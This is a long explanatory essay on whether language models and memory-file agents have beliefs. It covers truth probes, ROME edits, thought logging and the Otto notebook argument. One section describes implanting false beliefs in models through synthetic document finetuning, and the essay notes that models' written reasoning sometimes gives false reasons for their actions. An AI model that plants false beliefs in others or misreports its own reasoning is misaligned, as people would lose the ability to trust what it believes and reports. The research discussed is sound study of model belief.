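### Smith's two clauses and the edited tower

The part of a transformer most likely to meet Smith's two clauses is the weight change ROME makes to get the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

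The change meets clause (b), the causal one, over a limited range of behaviour. Adding it makes the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome and recommend Roman sights nearby, and subtracting it restores the original weights and answers. But the change fails to affect some answers that it should, such as the name of the famous tower in Paris. It can also affect unrelated answers. The LessWrong post cites a model that had been edited to place the Louvre in Rome, which then completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

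Clause (a), which requires that the numbers can naturally be read as a statement, is harder to meet. They can't be read at a glance, but neither could the coded version of the list program. ROME's account offers the start of a consistent scheme for reading them, in which the key picks out the Eiffel Tower and the value makes "Rome" likely. But nothing in that scheme separately stands for "is in". The value is whatever output a search found to make "Rome" follow a particular phrase.

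We can therefore read the change in two ways, as a statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome or as an instruction to favour "Rome" and related words whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up. The directions from Berlin fit the first reading better, but the Obama example suggests that the second is closer to the truth for some edits. By McDermott's renaming test, we shouldn't prefer the first reading just because the person who made the edit typed in a sentence about the tower. If we had found the same change in the weights without knowing where it came from, we would probably describe it as something between the two.

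The model's original belief that the tower is in Paris fits Smith's clauses less well than the edit does. ROME leaves a record of exactly which numbers it changed, but training left no record of which numbers it changed to store the original belief. The information seems to depend on many feed-forward blocks and sometimes on attention heads, and the model may use separate mechanisms to recall the city from the tower and the tower from the city. To delete this belief, someone would first have to decide which of the model's answers about towers, Paris and French restaurants belong to it.

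## How could one tell that a language model believes something?

Asking a language model a question isn't enough to tell what it believes. A model that says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might be reporting a belief, speaking for a character in a story, or continuing a text in which "Rome" is the most likely next word, and its output is the same in each case.

People can also say things they don't believe, and one remedy is to pay them for accuracy. Under the Brier scoring rule, someone who announces a probability of x for a claim receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person who is 80 percent sure can expect 84 cents from announcing 80 percent, but only 80 cents from claiming to be certain, so honesty pays best. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the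 money and might not care about it. They recommend looking inside the model instead. Researchers can read and change every number in a network and start each conversation from the same state, which they can't do with a person.

### Truth probes

A truth probe is a small classifier that tries to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The simplest kind takes four steps to build:

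1. Collect statements that are plainly true or plainly false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan".
2. Run each one through the model and record the vector at its last token in one layer.
3. Train the classifier to separate the two groups. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers "true" if the total is positive.
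4. Test the probe on statements that were not in its training set.

The probe receives only the vector, not the text. If it succeeds, the vector must contain something that differs between the true and false statements, though this may be something other than their truth.

Azaria and Mitchell built probes of this kind in 2023 and reported high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the test statements included no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about what guessing achieves. Accuracy fell even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

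Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labelled examples. It gives the probe a statement and its negation, and relies on the fact that exactly one of them is true. If the probe assigns the probability p to the statement and q to its negation, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from answering ½ to everything. But truth isn't the only property that belongs to exactly one sentence of each pair. Most Westerners accept "Paris is in France" and reject "Paris is not in France", so a probe that detected popular opinion would satisfy the formula equally well. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the method also failed easily when they reworded sentences with negations. Still, *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) credits Burns and colleagues with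 showing that a model can represent the right answer internally while giving a wrong one.

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark looked for a single direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. They found directions that carried over from one subject to another, but the directions differed for some closely related sets of statements, such as affirmative and negated statements about cities. One explanation they proposed was that models represent the truth of several kinds of statement but have no general feature for truth.

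More recent work suggests that the trouble with negation depends partly on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts classified such facts almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, the same probes labelled nearly all true negated statements as false and nearly all false ones as true. In the middle layers, they classified both affirmative and negated statements well.

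A simple mechanism would produce this pattern. Suppose the early layers register only whether the main words of a sentence belong together, and the probe learns to detect that:

| Statement | True? | Do "Paris" and the country belong together? | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | true |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no | false |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes | true |
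| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no | false |

The probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. A later layer could combine the association with the word "not", and a probe on that layer could detect something closer to truth. The failures of 2023 are therefore weak evidence that models don't represent truth at all. They are better evidence that we can learn little about what a probe has found from a high score on one kind of sentence.

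### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether a representation inside a model is like a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. Here is how they apply to "Paris is in France", along with how a knowledge base that stores in(paris, france) would do:

| Standard | What to check in the model | The stored sentence |
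|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe classifies the statement as true and does well on other facts the model should have learned. | Passes if the entries are mostly true. |
| Coherence | The probe classifies "Paris is not in France" as false, and gives matching answers for rewordings and for longer sentences built with "and". | Passes only as far as the program's rules connect the different forms. |
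| Uniformity | The same probe also works for numbers, plants and people. | Passes easily, because being on the list marks an entry as true whatever its subject. |
| Use | Shifting the activations from "true" towards "false" makes the model do worse at tasks that depend on where Paris is. | Passes in a program that reasons or acts from the entry, and fails in a file that nothing opens. |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because an investigator has to start somewhere. Someone learning an unknown language from its speakers similarly starts by assuming that they know whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein also think that true beliefs are worth ascribing to a model mainly because they would explain why it performs so well. The accuracy requirement distinguishes the traffic office's program from the novelist's, which drew the same inferences about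 a town that doesn't exist.

Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a probe detects truth, though. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, which excludes claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". On settled questions, truth nearly always coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, so a probe that had learned to detect one of those properties instead would also score well.

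Uniformity is the standard that a list of sentences meets best, and the one with the weakest evidence from language models in 2024. Herrmann and Levinstein describe it as a pragmatic requirement. If a model recorded truth differently for every subject, it might still track the truth, but nobody could use a probe trained on statements about cities to find out what it believed about job applicants. A model's failure to meet this standard may therefore be due as much to the limits of our instruments as to the model itself.

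Use is the hardest criterion to test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it choose the newspaper, the representation probably functioned as a belief. In most tasks, it is less clear how changing a belief should change the model's output. True beliefs are equally useful to a model trying to inform people and one trying to deceive them, but the two models will write different things. Marks and Tegmark intervened on their truth directions, but their task was to classify statements as true or false, which is a narrow part of what a belief should affect.

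### Implanting a false belief

Another way to study belief is to give a model a false one and see how far its effects reach. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. The claims fell into four groups:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025
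- invented events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

They compared three methods. For the first, another model wrote 20 persuasive prompts asserting the claim, and they used the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, which edits weights directly. The third was synthetic document finetuning, in which a model trains on thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and reports that take the claim for granted. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, at a cost of about $80, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The belief usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to appear.

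One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). To test how widely the belief affected the model's answers, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Baking temperature isn't mentioned in the budget question, but it affects the answer because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Both the prompted models and those trained on documents usually answered as if the false claims were true. Models with edited weights mostly didn't, which is consistent with the gaps in the Eiffel Tower edit.

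The prompted models abandoned the implanted claims when challenged. The researchers told each model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Models trained on documents usually kept the belief, except for some of the blatantly false claims. A reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, also kept its implanted beliefs when given up to 1,200 tokens to think about them, and changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases.

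These tests can distinguish a belief from a supposition. When the researchers told an unaltered model to pretend that a claim was true, it gave the expected answers to open questions, but often failed to do so once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The trained models kept giving the expected answers in the same situation, so they probably weren't just pretending. The pretending model, like the what-if store, could use a sentence without treating it as true.

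However, these tests are better at measuring how firmly a model holds a belief than how reasonably it does so. A belief should respond to evidence, so someone who had read many bad cookery articles should change their mind when a friend points out the contradictions. The trained models often responded by arguing for the belief instead, citing details from the invented documents. It also made no difference to the models' beliefs whether the documents attributed claims to well-known institutions, fictional ones or none at all.

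To look for evidence inside the model, Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. When a claim had been implanted by prompting or by training on documents, the probe usually classified it as true and the original fact as false, though not for the most blatant errors. But prompted models often abandoned the same claims as soon as somebody argued with them, which makes it harder to treat the probe as a test of belief. Either a model can believe something for as long as it is in the prompt, or the probe detects something less than belief, such as what the conversation so far treats as true.

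In a stricter test, researchers looked for any linear probe that could separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five invented earlier events.

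A probe may be able to detect an implanted claim even if the model believes it. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have picked up traces of these words. Part of the probe also responded to hypothetical scenarios, which would be more worrying if it meant that the model represented some implanted claims as suppositions.

The gap between prompting and training has since narrowed. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents that treat the facts in a marked part of the prompt as true, so that the model will adopt new facts placed there. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but over several turns of push-back the resulting beliefs were weaker than those of models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

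### Logging a model's thoughts

Probes and implanted beliefs both test claims that a researcher has chosen in advance. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more ambitious goal, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take a full description of a system's computations, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and list its propositional attitudes as they change. For a delivery van's route planner, part of the log might look like this:

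```
Goal                        The parcel gets across the river.
Judgement (credence 0.8)    The bridge is closed.
Goal                        The van takes the tunnel.
Action                      The van turns towards the tunnel.
```

Credence is degree of belief, so the program in this example is 80 percent confident. The log can't include every attitude, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most important ones.

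The log has to contain whole propositions, because concepts alone are ambiguous. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The log must also record the system's attitude toward each proposition, since believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal.

No current method can do all of this. Chalmers finds a different gap in each:

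- Probes can read propositions in small, artificial worlds. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that a probe could tell which colour of piece was on a given square. When they changed the activations to put a white piece where there had been a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. But someone has to train each probe on questions whose answers are already known.
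- Sparse autoencoders can turn up things nobody was looking for. One found 34 million features in a Claude model, with only about a hundred active at a time. Most that researchers can interpret seem to stand for concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and not for propositions about them.
- A model's written reasoning already consists of sentences, and may state goals and probabilities too. Unfortunately it is often incomplete, and sometimes gives false reasons for what the model did.

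Researchers have tried to get from concepts to propositions by training a probe to detect which concepts a model has linked. If a text says where several people live, the probe can detect that the model has linked Greg with Italy, which gives the proposition LivesIn(Greg, Italy). So far this works only for a few kinds of statement. There is even less work on attitudes other than belief, and Chalmers expects the whole programme to take decades.

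A theory of what gives inner states their content would help, but philosophers haven't agreed on a complete one. Most proposals appeal to a state's causes, its effects, or both, as the answers to Searle did. Probes provide evidence about the causes, and interventions such as the altered Othello board provide evidence about the effects.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, may have come closest to a log of active thoughts, though it records only single words. They calculated how a small change to the vector at one layer affects what the model writes at that point and later, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. For each token in the vocabulary, this gives a direction in the activations that represents a readiness to say that token. The strongest directions give a short list of words that the model may never write.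 Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations to the small part of a person's brain activity that the person can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider". The researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In another test, one swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match.

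Another experiment is relevant to Stich's distinction between beliefs and the states below them. The model was given a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the model's "Spanish" direction with "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. So the model has one form of information about the language that it can report and reason from, and another that only guides its writing. Only the first form seems to have the access and inferential integration that Stich required of beliefs.

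A word's presence on the list doesn't yet show a belief. "Spider" is neither true nor false, and a word can be on the list without the model accepting any claim about it. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" came to the top of the list. The model had oranges in mind, in some sense, but it had been given no claim about them to believe.

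### The case against belief and the case for it

Murray Shanahan made the best-known argument that language models believe nothing. In a passage that Herrmann and Levinstein quote, he wrote in 2022 that a "bare-bones" model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". If we ask such a model where the Eiffel Tower is, it finds words that would plausibly come next. "Paris" is a plausible continuation, but so is a false answer if the text is a fantasy novel. The task is to predict what people write, whether or not it is true. The argument is strongest for a bare model, which developers have not yet trained to give correct answers or connected to anything besides text.

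Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system does it. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, and they came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped. Predicting text might likewise be easier for a model that distinguishes true statements from false ones.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows on a small scale how a language model could develop a direction that separates true statements from false ones. In the paper, a one-layer network is trained on sequences that each contain two statements. Either both statements are true, or both have random endings. If the first is false, knowing the facts doesn't help predict how the second ends, so the network does better by becoming less confident. During training, the network first learned the facts, then developed a truth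 direction and used it to adjust its confidence. Such a direction could emerge even when all the training sequences were true.

This defeats the claim that a system which only predicts sequences can't track truth, but it doesn't show that large models believe things. A supporter of Shanahan can answer that the toy network tracks whether a text is reliable, which helps it predict the text, and that this is different from believing something oneself. The prompted models that treated a claim as true until someone challenged it give this answer some support.

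There are two main arguments that models have beliefs, and Chalmers notes that Goldstein and Levinstein consider both in "Does ChatGPT have a mind?" One starts from internal representation. We say that certain brain cells represent edges because edges make them fire and later processing uses the result. Some states of language models also carry information about the world, and altering those states changes the output to match. Anyone who accepts this evidence for brains but rejects it for networks has to name a relevant difference, such as consciousness or a causal connection to the things represented, and argue that belief requires it.

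The other argument, from behaviour, is made by interpretationists, who hold that a system has whatever beliefs make the best sense of what it does. The model trained on cake documents put 450°F into its oven code, adjusted its bakery estimates and defended the figure in debate. It is hard to find a simpler explanation for all this than that the model believes bakers use 450°F. A prompted model would do much the same until the debate, which is a reason to require a wide range of behaviour before ascribing a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs, partly because models could do little except produce text. That reason has weakened as models have begun to write programs and use tools.

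Chalmers expects the dispute to be partly verbal, because "belief" covers several notions and a model might satisfy only some of them. For practical purposes, he suggests speaking of generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind and can be had even by a thermostat. This lets researchers continue their work without settling the dispute, but a successful thought log then wouldn't show that a model had beliefs in the ordinary sense.

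He also discusses the objection that models are too unreliable to believe anything. He says that a model seems to have a false belief if it gives the same wrong answer however people ask. If its answer depends on the wording, it may be in what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls a state of in-between believing, as people sometimes are. One of Slocum and colleagues' models fits that description. After training on documents about the inverse cube law, it used the law to solve physics problems. But it correctly said that the law was false when they asked it to criticise a text that stated the law.

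## Are an AI agent's memory files its beliefs?

A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so when a conversation ends, nothing in the model records what the user told it. Developers of AI agents therefore give the model files where it can write notes. An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop, carries out the actions the model chooses, such as booking a table, and feeds the results back to it as text. If an agent's notes include the sentence "The user is vegetarian", anyone can read it in the file, whereas nobody can read what a model has learned about the Eiffel Tower by looking at its weights.

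### The memory stream

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes an early design in which a version of ChatGPT controlled 25 characters in a small simulated town. Each character had a memory stream, a list of English sentences stored with the times they were written and last used. The researchers supplied the first entries, which for a pharmacist named John Lin included the sentence that he thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind and nice man. The program then added whatever the character observed, such as "The refrigerator is empty."

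A stream soon grew too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The program therefore gave every entry a score and put the highest-scoring ones into the prompt:

score = recency + importance + relevance

- Recency falls by half a percent for each hour of game time since the program last retrieved the entry, so it halves in a little under six days.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives an entry when it is new. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking someone out on a date got 8.
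- Relevance is the similarity between a vector for the entry and a vector for the current situation.

The program scaled all three to between 0 and 1 before adding them. Recency depends on when an entry was last used, not when it was written, so an out-of-date entry can stay near the top if it is used often.

Two or three times a day, the program also had the model draw general conclusions from the entries and added these to the stream. One was that Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15", where the numbers refer to other entries. This resembles the list program's explanation of why grass is green, but the model wrote the list of reasons itself, and removing entry 8 might not have changed the conclusion.

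According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most memory systems that retrieve entries still use this scoring scheme. The paper also notes that the stream was append-only, so the program could add entries but not correct them.

### Files that the model can edit

Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers who build agents on Claude, describes a memory system that allows corrections. Claude can ask to view, create, edit, rename or delete files in a memory directory, and the developer's program carries out these requests on storage that the developer controls. When the tool is on, Anthropic automatically adds to the prompt an instruction that begins "ALWAYS VIEW YOUR MEMORY DIRECTORY BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE". The instruction also tells Claude to record its progress as it works, because its context might be reset at any moment.

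In this system, Claude receives a list of file names and sizes and opens the files that look useful, without a retrieval score. The text of those files becomes part of its input. Claude may not open a relevant file if the file's name is unhelpful.

To revise a note, Claude gives the old text and the new text, for example "Favorite color: blue" and "Favorite color: green". In the version Anthropic recommends, the edit fails unless the old text appears in the file exactly once, word for word. If Claude deletes "The user is vegetarian", a second note that reads "no meat for this user" remains. Anthropic also suggests that developers periodically delete files that Claude hasn't opened for a long time, so an agent can lose a true and useful note just because it hasn't needed it recently.

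### A network in place of the deduction routine

Agents with memory files have a lot in common with the Advice Taker:

| | Advice Taker | Agent with memory files |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Sentences in a logical notation | Sentences in English |
| How a person changes its behaviour | By adding a sentence | By telling the agent something, which it writes down |
| How it finds relevant sentences | By searching property lists under standing orders | By a score, or by the model's choice of files |
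| What draws the conclusions | A routine that matches symbols | A trained network |

The last row shows the important difference. If the Advice Taker stored vegetarian(user), it would need more sentences before it could choose a restaurant, such as that vegetarians don't eat meat and that steakhouses mostly serve it. Cyc's staff spent decades writing down knowledge of this kind. The agent needs only the note, because the network learned the rest in training.

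On the other hand, the Advice Taker's routine always draws the conclusions its rule allows, while whether a network draws the conclusion we expect depends on everything else in its input. McCarthy thought declarative sentences had the advantage that their order matters little. An agent's notes have only part of this advantage. *StaleBench* (2026) tests memory systems on facts that have changed, and finds that when the old and new versions both reach the model, the damage depends on their order and on whether the entries show the year. In one comparison, two systems ranked the same entry first for every question, yet their final accuracy differed by 29.5 points in one case and 65.6 in another when the entries had no dates.

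### Booking a table

Suppose a file contains the sentence "The user is vegetarian." In today's conversation, the user says that the ribs at their brother's barbecue were the best they have ever had, then asks the agent to book a restaurant for Friday.

If the agent doesn't retrieve the note, it may well choose a steakhouse. One mistake doesn't show that it lacked the belief, since people also forget things they believe. But if the agent never opens the file when it books restaurants, the note has no more effect on its bookings than a sentence on a disk that no program reads.

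The agent may instead retrieve the note and book the steakhouse anyway. The network may have treated the note as out of date because of the remark about ribs. In that case the agent should also edit the file, or the next conversation will start from the old note. Alternatively, the note may have had no effect. An investigator can distinguish these cases by rerunning the conversation without that remark. If the agent now picks vegetarian restaurants, and stops doing so when the investigator also deletes the note, then the note had an influence but the remark outweighed it.

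If the agent retrieves the note and books a vegetarian restaurant, the note has probably played part of the role of a belief. But it might still serve only as an instruction about restaurants, like a line in the instruction program. A belief should also affect other tasks. If the user asks for a week's shopping list, the agent should leave out the bacon, and if a friend asks what to cook for the user, it shouldn't suggest lamb.

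Following the note without hesitation isn't ideal either, because the ribs are evidence against it. The user may have stopped being vegetarian, may never have been one, or may be vegetarian only at home. *MemConflict* (2026) distinguishes these three kinds of conflict, in which a fact has changed, two statements contradict each other, or a fact holds only under certain conditions. An agent that asked the user, or booked somewhere with good vegetarian and meat dishes, would be treating the note as a belief that could be wrong.

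### When a note contradicts the weights

The network learned nothing about this user's diet in training, so the note can conflict only with other text in the input. A note that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would also conflict with what the network learned in training.

Slocum and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model often answers at first as if a false claim in its prompt were true, but tends to stop once somebody challenges the claim. The experiments used persuasive prompts, so a plain line in a notes file might have less influence.

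A note that contradicts the weights may therefore work more like a supposition than a belief. The note about the user's diet is a better candidate for a belief, because the weights contain no earlier information about this user for the model to revert to if someone challenges the note.

### Do agents keep their notes up to date?

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions about long simulated chat histories. In the standard version, each history has about 115,000 tokens, and the important facts come up in passing. For example, a user might ask for help with car insurance rather than announce that they have bought a car. Some questions require facts from several conversations, some have no answer in the history, and 78 are about facts that a later conversation updates.

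In August 2024 the researchers tried 97 of the questions on ChatGPT, with chat histories about a tenth as long. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, answered 58 percent correctly from its memory, while GPT-4o with the whole history in its prompt answered 92 percent correctly. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on.

Some systems now score much higher. *MemStrata* (2026) reports 92.6 percent for its own system on all 500 questions and 87.6 percent for a rival, Letta. On the 78 updates, the two systems got 74 and 72 right. *FluctlightDB* (2026) reports 97.4 percent overall, but on the harder question types the answering model received the conversations that contained the answer, so the score is weak evidence about retrieval.

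Other recent results are far lower. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system gets 58 percent with one answering model and 66 percent with another. *MINDSET* (2026) compares six methods on the 78 updates, and its own method scores highest, at 69 percent. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) explains that such scores can't be ranked because research teams use different prompts and different models to answer the questions and mark the answers. It also reports that its own method for managing old entries lowered accuracy on updates by 6.4 points, and withdraws an earlier claim of a 6.4-point gain because no record of that result survives.

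The updates in this benchmark are explicit. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested 400 cases in which the user never mentions that an old fact has changed. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The best of the existing models they tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with these percentages of correct answers:

| Example of the question | The new message is about the same fact | The new message is about something else |
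|---|---|---|
| Does the user still commute by cycling? | 92 | 69 |
| Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan? | 30 | 14 |
| Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71 | 55 |

The broken leg belongs in the right-hand column because the message is about the user's health, not their commute. The left-hand column covers cases such as a user who lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland flat. Overall, Gemini scored 55.2 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 percent. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

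In the second row, an assistant that goes along with the assumption of daily cycling isn't clearly making a mistake, because the question is itself the latest evidence about the user, and broken legs heal. The gap between the first and third rows is harder to excuse, because in some cases the model can report that the old fact no longer holds, yet gives advice that depends on it. Our answer to what the model believed about the user's commute would therefore depend on which question we used as the test.

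Chao and colleagues also examined the errors of LightMem, a memory system running on the older model GPT-4o mini. On questions like the one about the commute plan, LightMem retrieved the new information 68 percent of the time, but the model still failed in 79 percent of those cases, even with the right note in its input. When new information made an old entry obsolete, LightMem often looked up that entry, but it flagged only 3.3 percent of the obsolete entries it looked up as needing a change.

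The researchers' own system checks old entries as soon as new information comes in and marks each one as current, out of date, replaced or unknown. This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68 percent. It helped least with questions like the one about the commute plan, where the system scored 32 and 43 percent.

A correct answer doesn't show that a note produced it, either. In *DyadMem* (2026), the system with the highest overall score, 74.9 percent, had recorded only 18.6 percent of what it should have. About 8 percent of the answers that earned credit had no support in the notes the system retrieved. The model might have guessed them or worked them out from something else.

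Newer benchmarks test more than an agent's answers to questions. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) tests whether memory helps an agent become experienced in a specialised environment, using records of more than 100 million tokens. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) comes closest to the restaurant case. It lets an agent act in a simulated world, then checks the state of that world to see whether the agent acted on the latest information. This is a better test of what an agent believes than asking it more questions.

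### Otto's notebook

Philosophers were debating whether a notebook can hold a person's beliefs before language models existed. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes an imaginary man named Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

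Clark and Chalmers argue that saying Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook would add a pointless extra step to the explanation of nearly everything he does.

They list four features that make Otto's case convincing. An agent has some of them:

| Otto | An agent with memory files |
|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant. | Claude's instructions are to look at its directory first, though it need not open every file. |
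| He can get the information easily. | Usually true, but a search can miss the right entry. |
| He automatically endorses what he finds. | The model may endorse a note, weigh it against other text or ignore it. |
| He consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is there. | The agent may have written the note after the user told it something, but nobody knows whether it did so consciously. |

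Clark and Chalmers doubted that the fourth feature was necessary, since a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception. John Lin's good opinion of Sam Moore lacks this feature, because the researchers put it into his memory.

The third feature is the hardest for agents to meet, but we shouldn't apply it too strictly. If a guard tells Otto that the museum has moved, he ought to doubt his notebook. He only needs to endorse an entry when he has no reason to question it. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes a man called Dotto, who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, although they are always right. Dotto surely doesn't believe that a woman is called Maria just because "Maria" comes to mind when he sees her. Endorsement therefore seems to matter for ordinary memory as well as for notebooks.

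An agent would have this feature if its notes normally guided it and stopped guiding it only when there was evidence against them. In the tests by Chao and colleagues, LightMem often kept old notes despite new evidence, and often retrieved the new evidence without using it.

Two recent papers argue more confidently that agents' notes are beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that the sentences in the memories of the simulated town's characters are beliefs by Fodor's standards, because they can be true or false and directly affect what the characters do. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) holds that a stored sentence counts as a belief, rather than a desire or a plan, because of the role the agent's architecture assigns to it. That is the right sort of reason, since the what-if store and the knowledge base also differed only in the roles they gave the same sentence. But whether a sentence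 actually plays the role its designer intended depends on how the network responds to it, which can vary between models and even between notes.

### Objections to beliefs outside the head

Some critics object that Otto has to look in his notebook, whereas Inga simply remembers. Clark and Chalmers reply that if Otto and his notebook form a single system, then reading an entry moves information within that system, as remembering does within Inga's brain. The objection has less force against an agent, because its notes, the user's remarks and its own earlier reasoning all reach the network in the same way, as tokens. The drawback is that only the surrounding text marks a note as the agent's own memory rather than something it has just read.

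Another objection is that depending on a thing doesn't make it part of you. A pianist can't play without a piano, but the piano isn't part of the pianist. *Memory in the Loop* (2026), which applies Clark and Chalmers's argument to agents, calls this the coupling-constitution objection and accepts that its argument works only for people who think a state's role decides what it is. The objection is strongest for Otto, whose body has an obvious boundary. An agent is a collection of programs and files, and its boundary isn't obviously the boundary of the network.

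Critics also point out that the words in a notebook, unlike thoughts, seem to have meaning only because people use them. This applies to an agent's files too. If the network has semantic originality, as Smith thought people do, it may be able to use English sentences as Otto does, but an English file won't provide that originality if the network lacks it. This is Searle's objection again, and it counts against beliefs in the weights as much as beliefs in the files.

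### Whose belief would it be?

If these objections fail and the note about the vegetarian user expresses a belief, the believer can't easily be the model alone, because many agents use the same weights. One agent's file might contain the note that Luigi's is closed on Fridays, and another's that it is open. If the model were the believer, it would believe both. It makes more sense to ascribe each belief to the model together with the file that contains the note.

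Clark and Chalmers use a similar case. Twin Otto's body is identical to Otto's, but his notebook lists the museum on 51st Street, so he goes there. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the two have different beliefs. The case is hypothetical for people, but developers run agents with identical weights and different files every day.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers also denies that the believer is the model. He argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, and that this entity has what he calls quasi-beliefs. Memory files complicate this account because they outlast conversations, and a developer could let two conversations use the same directory at once. If the agent in one of them deletes the note about the user's diet, the agent in the other won't find it the next time it looks. We could describe this as one believer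 taking part in two conversations or as two believers sharing a notebook. Clark and Chalmers leave room for sharing, since they suggest that a waiter at someone's favourite restaurant might store that person's beliefs about their favourite meals.

A developer can also replace the model and keep the files, since Anthropic's tool works with all Claude models from Claude 4 onwards. If the new model reads the note and books vegetarian restaurants, we would naturally say that the agent still believes the user is vegetarian. If the new model ignored its notes, the agent would have lost the belief, even though the file had not changed. The agent's belief that ribs are meat, by contrast, depends on the weights and would survive the loss of the whole directory.
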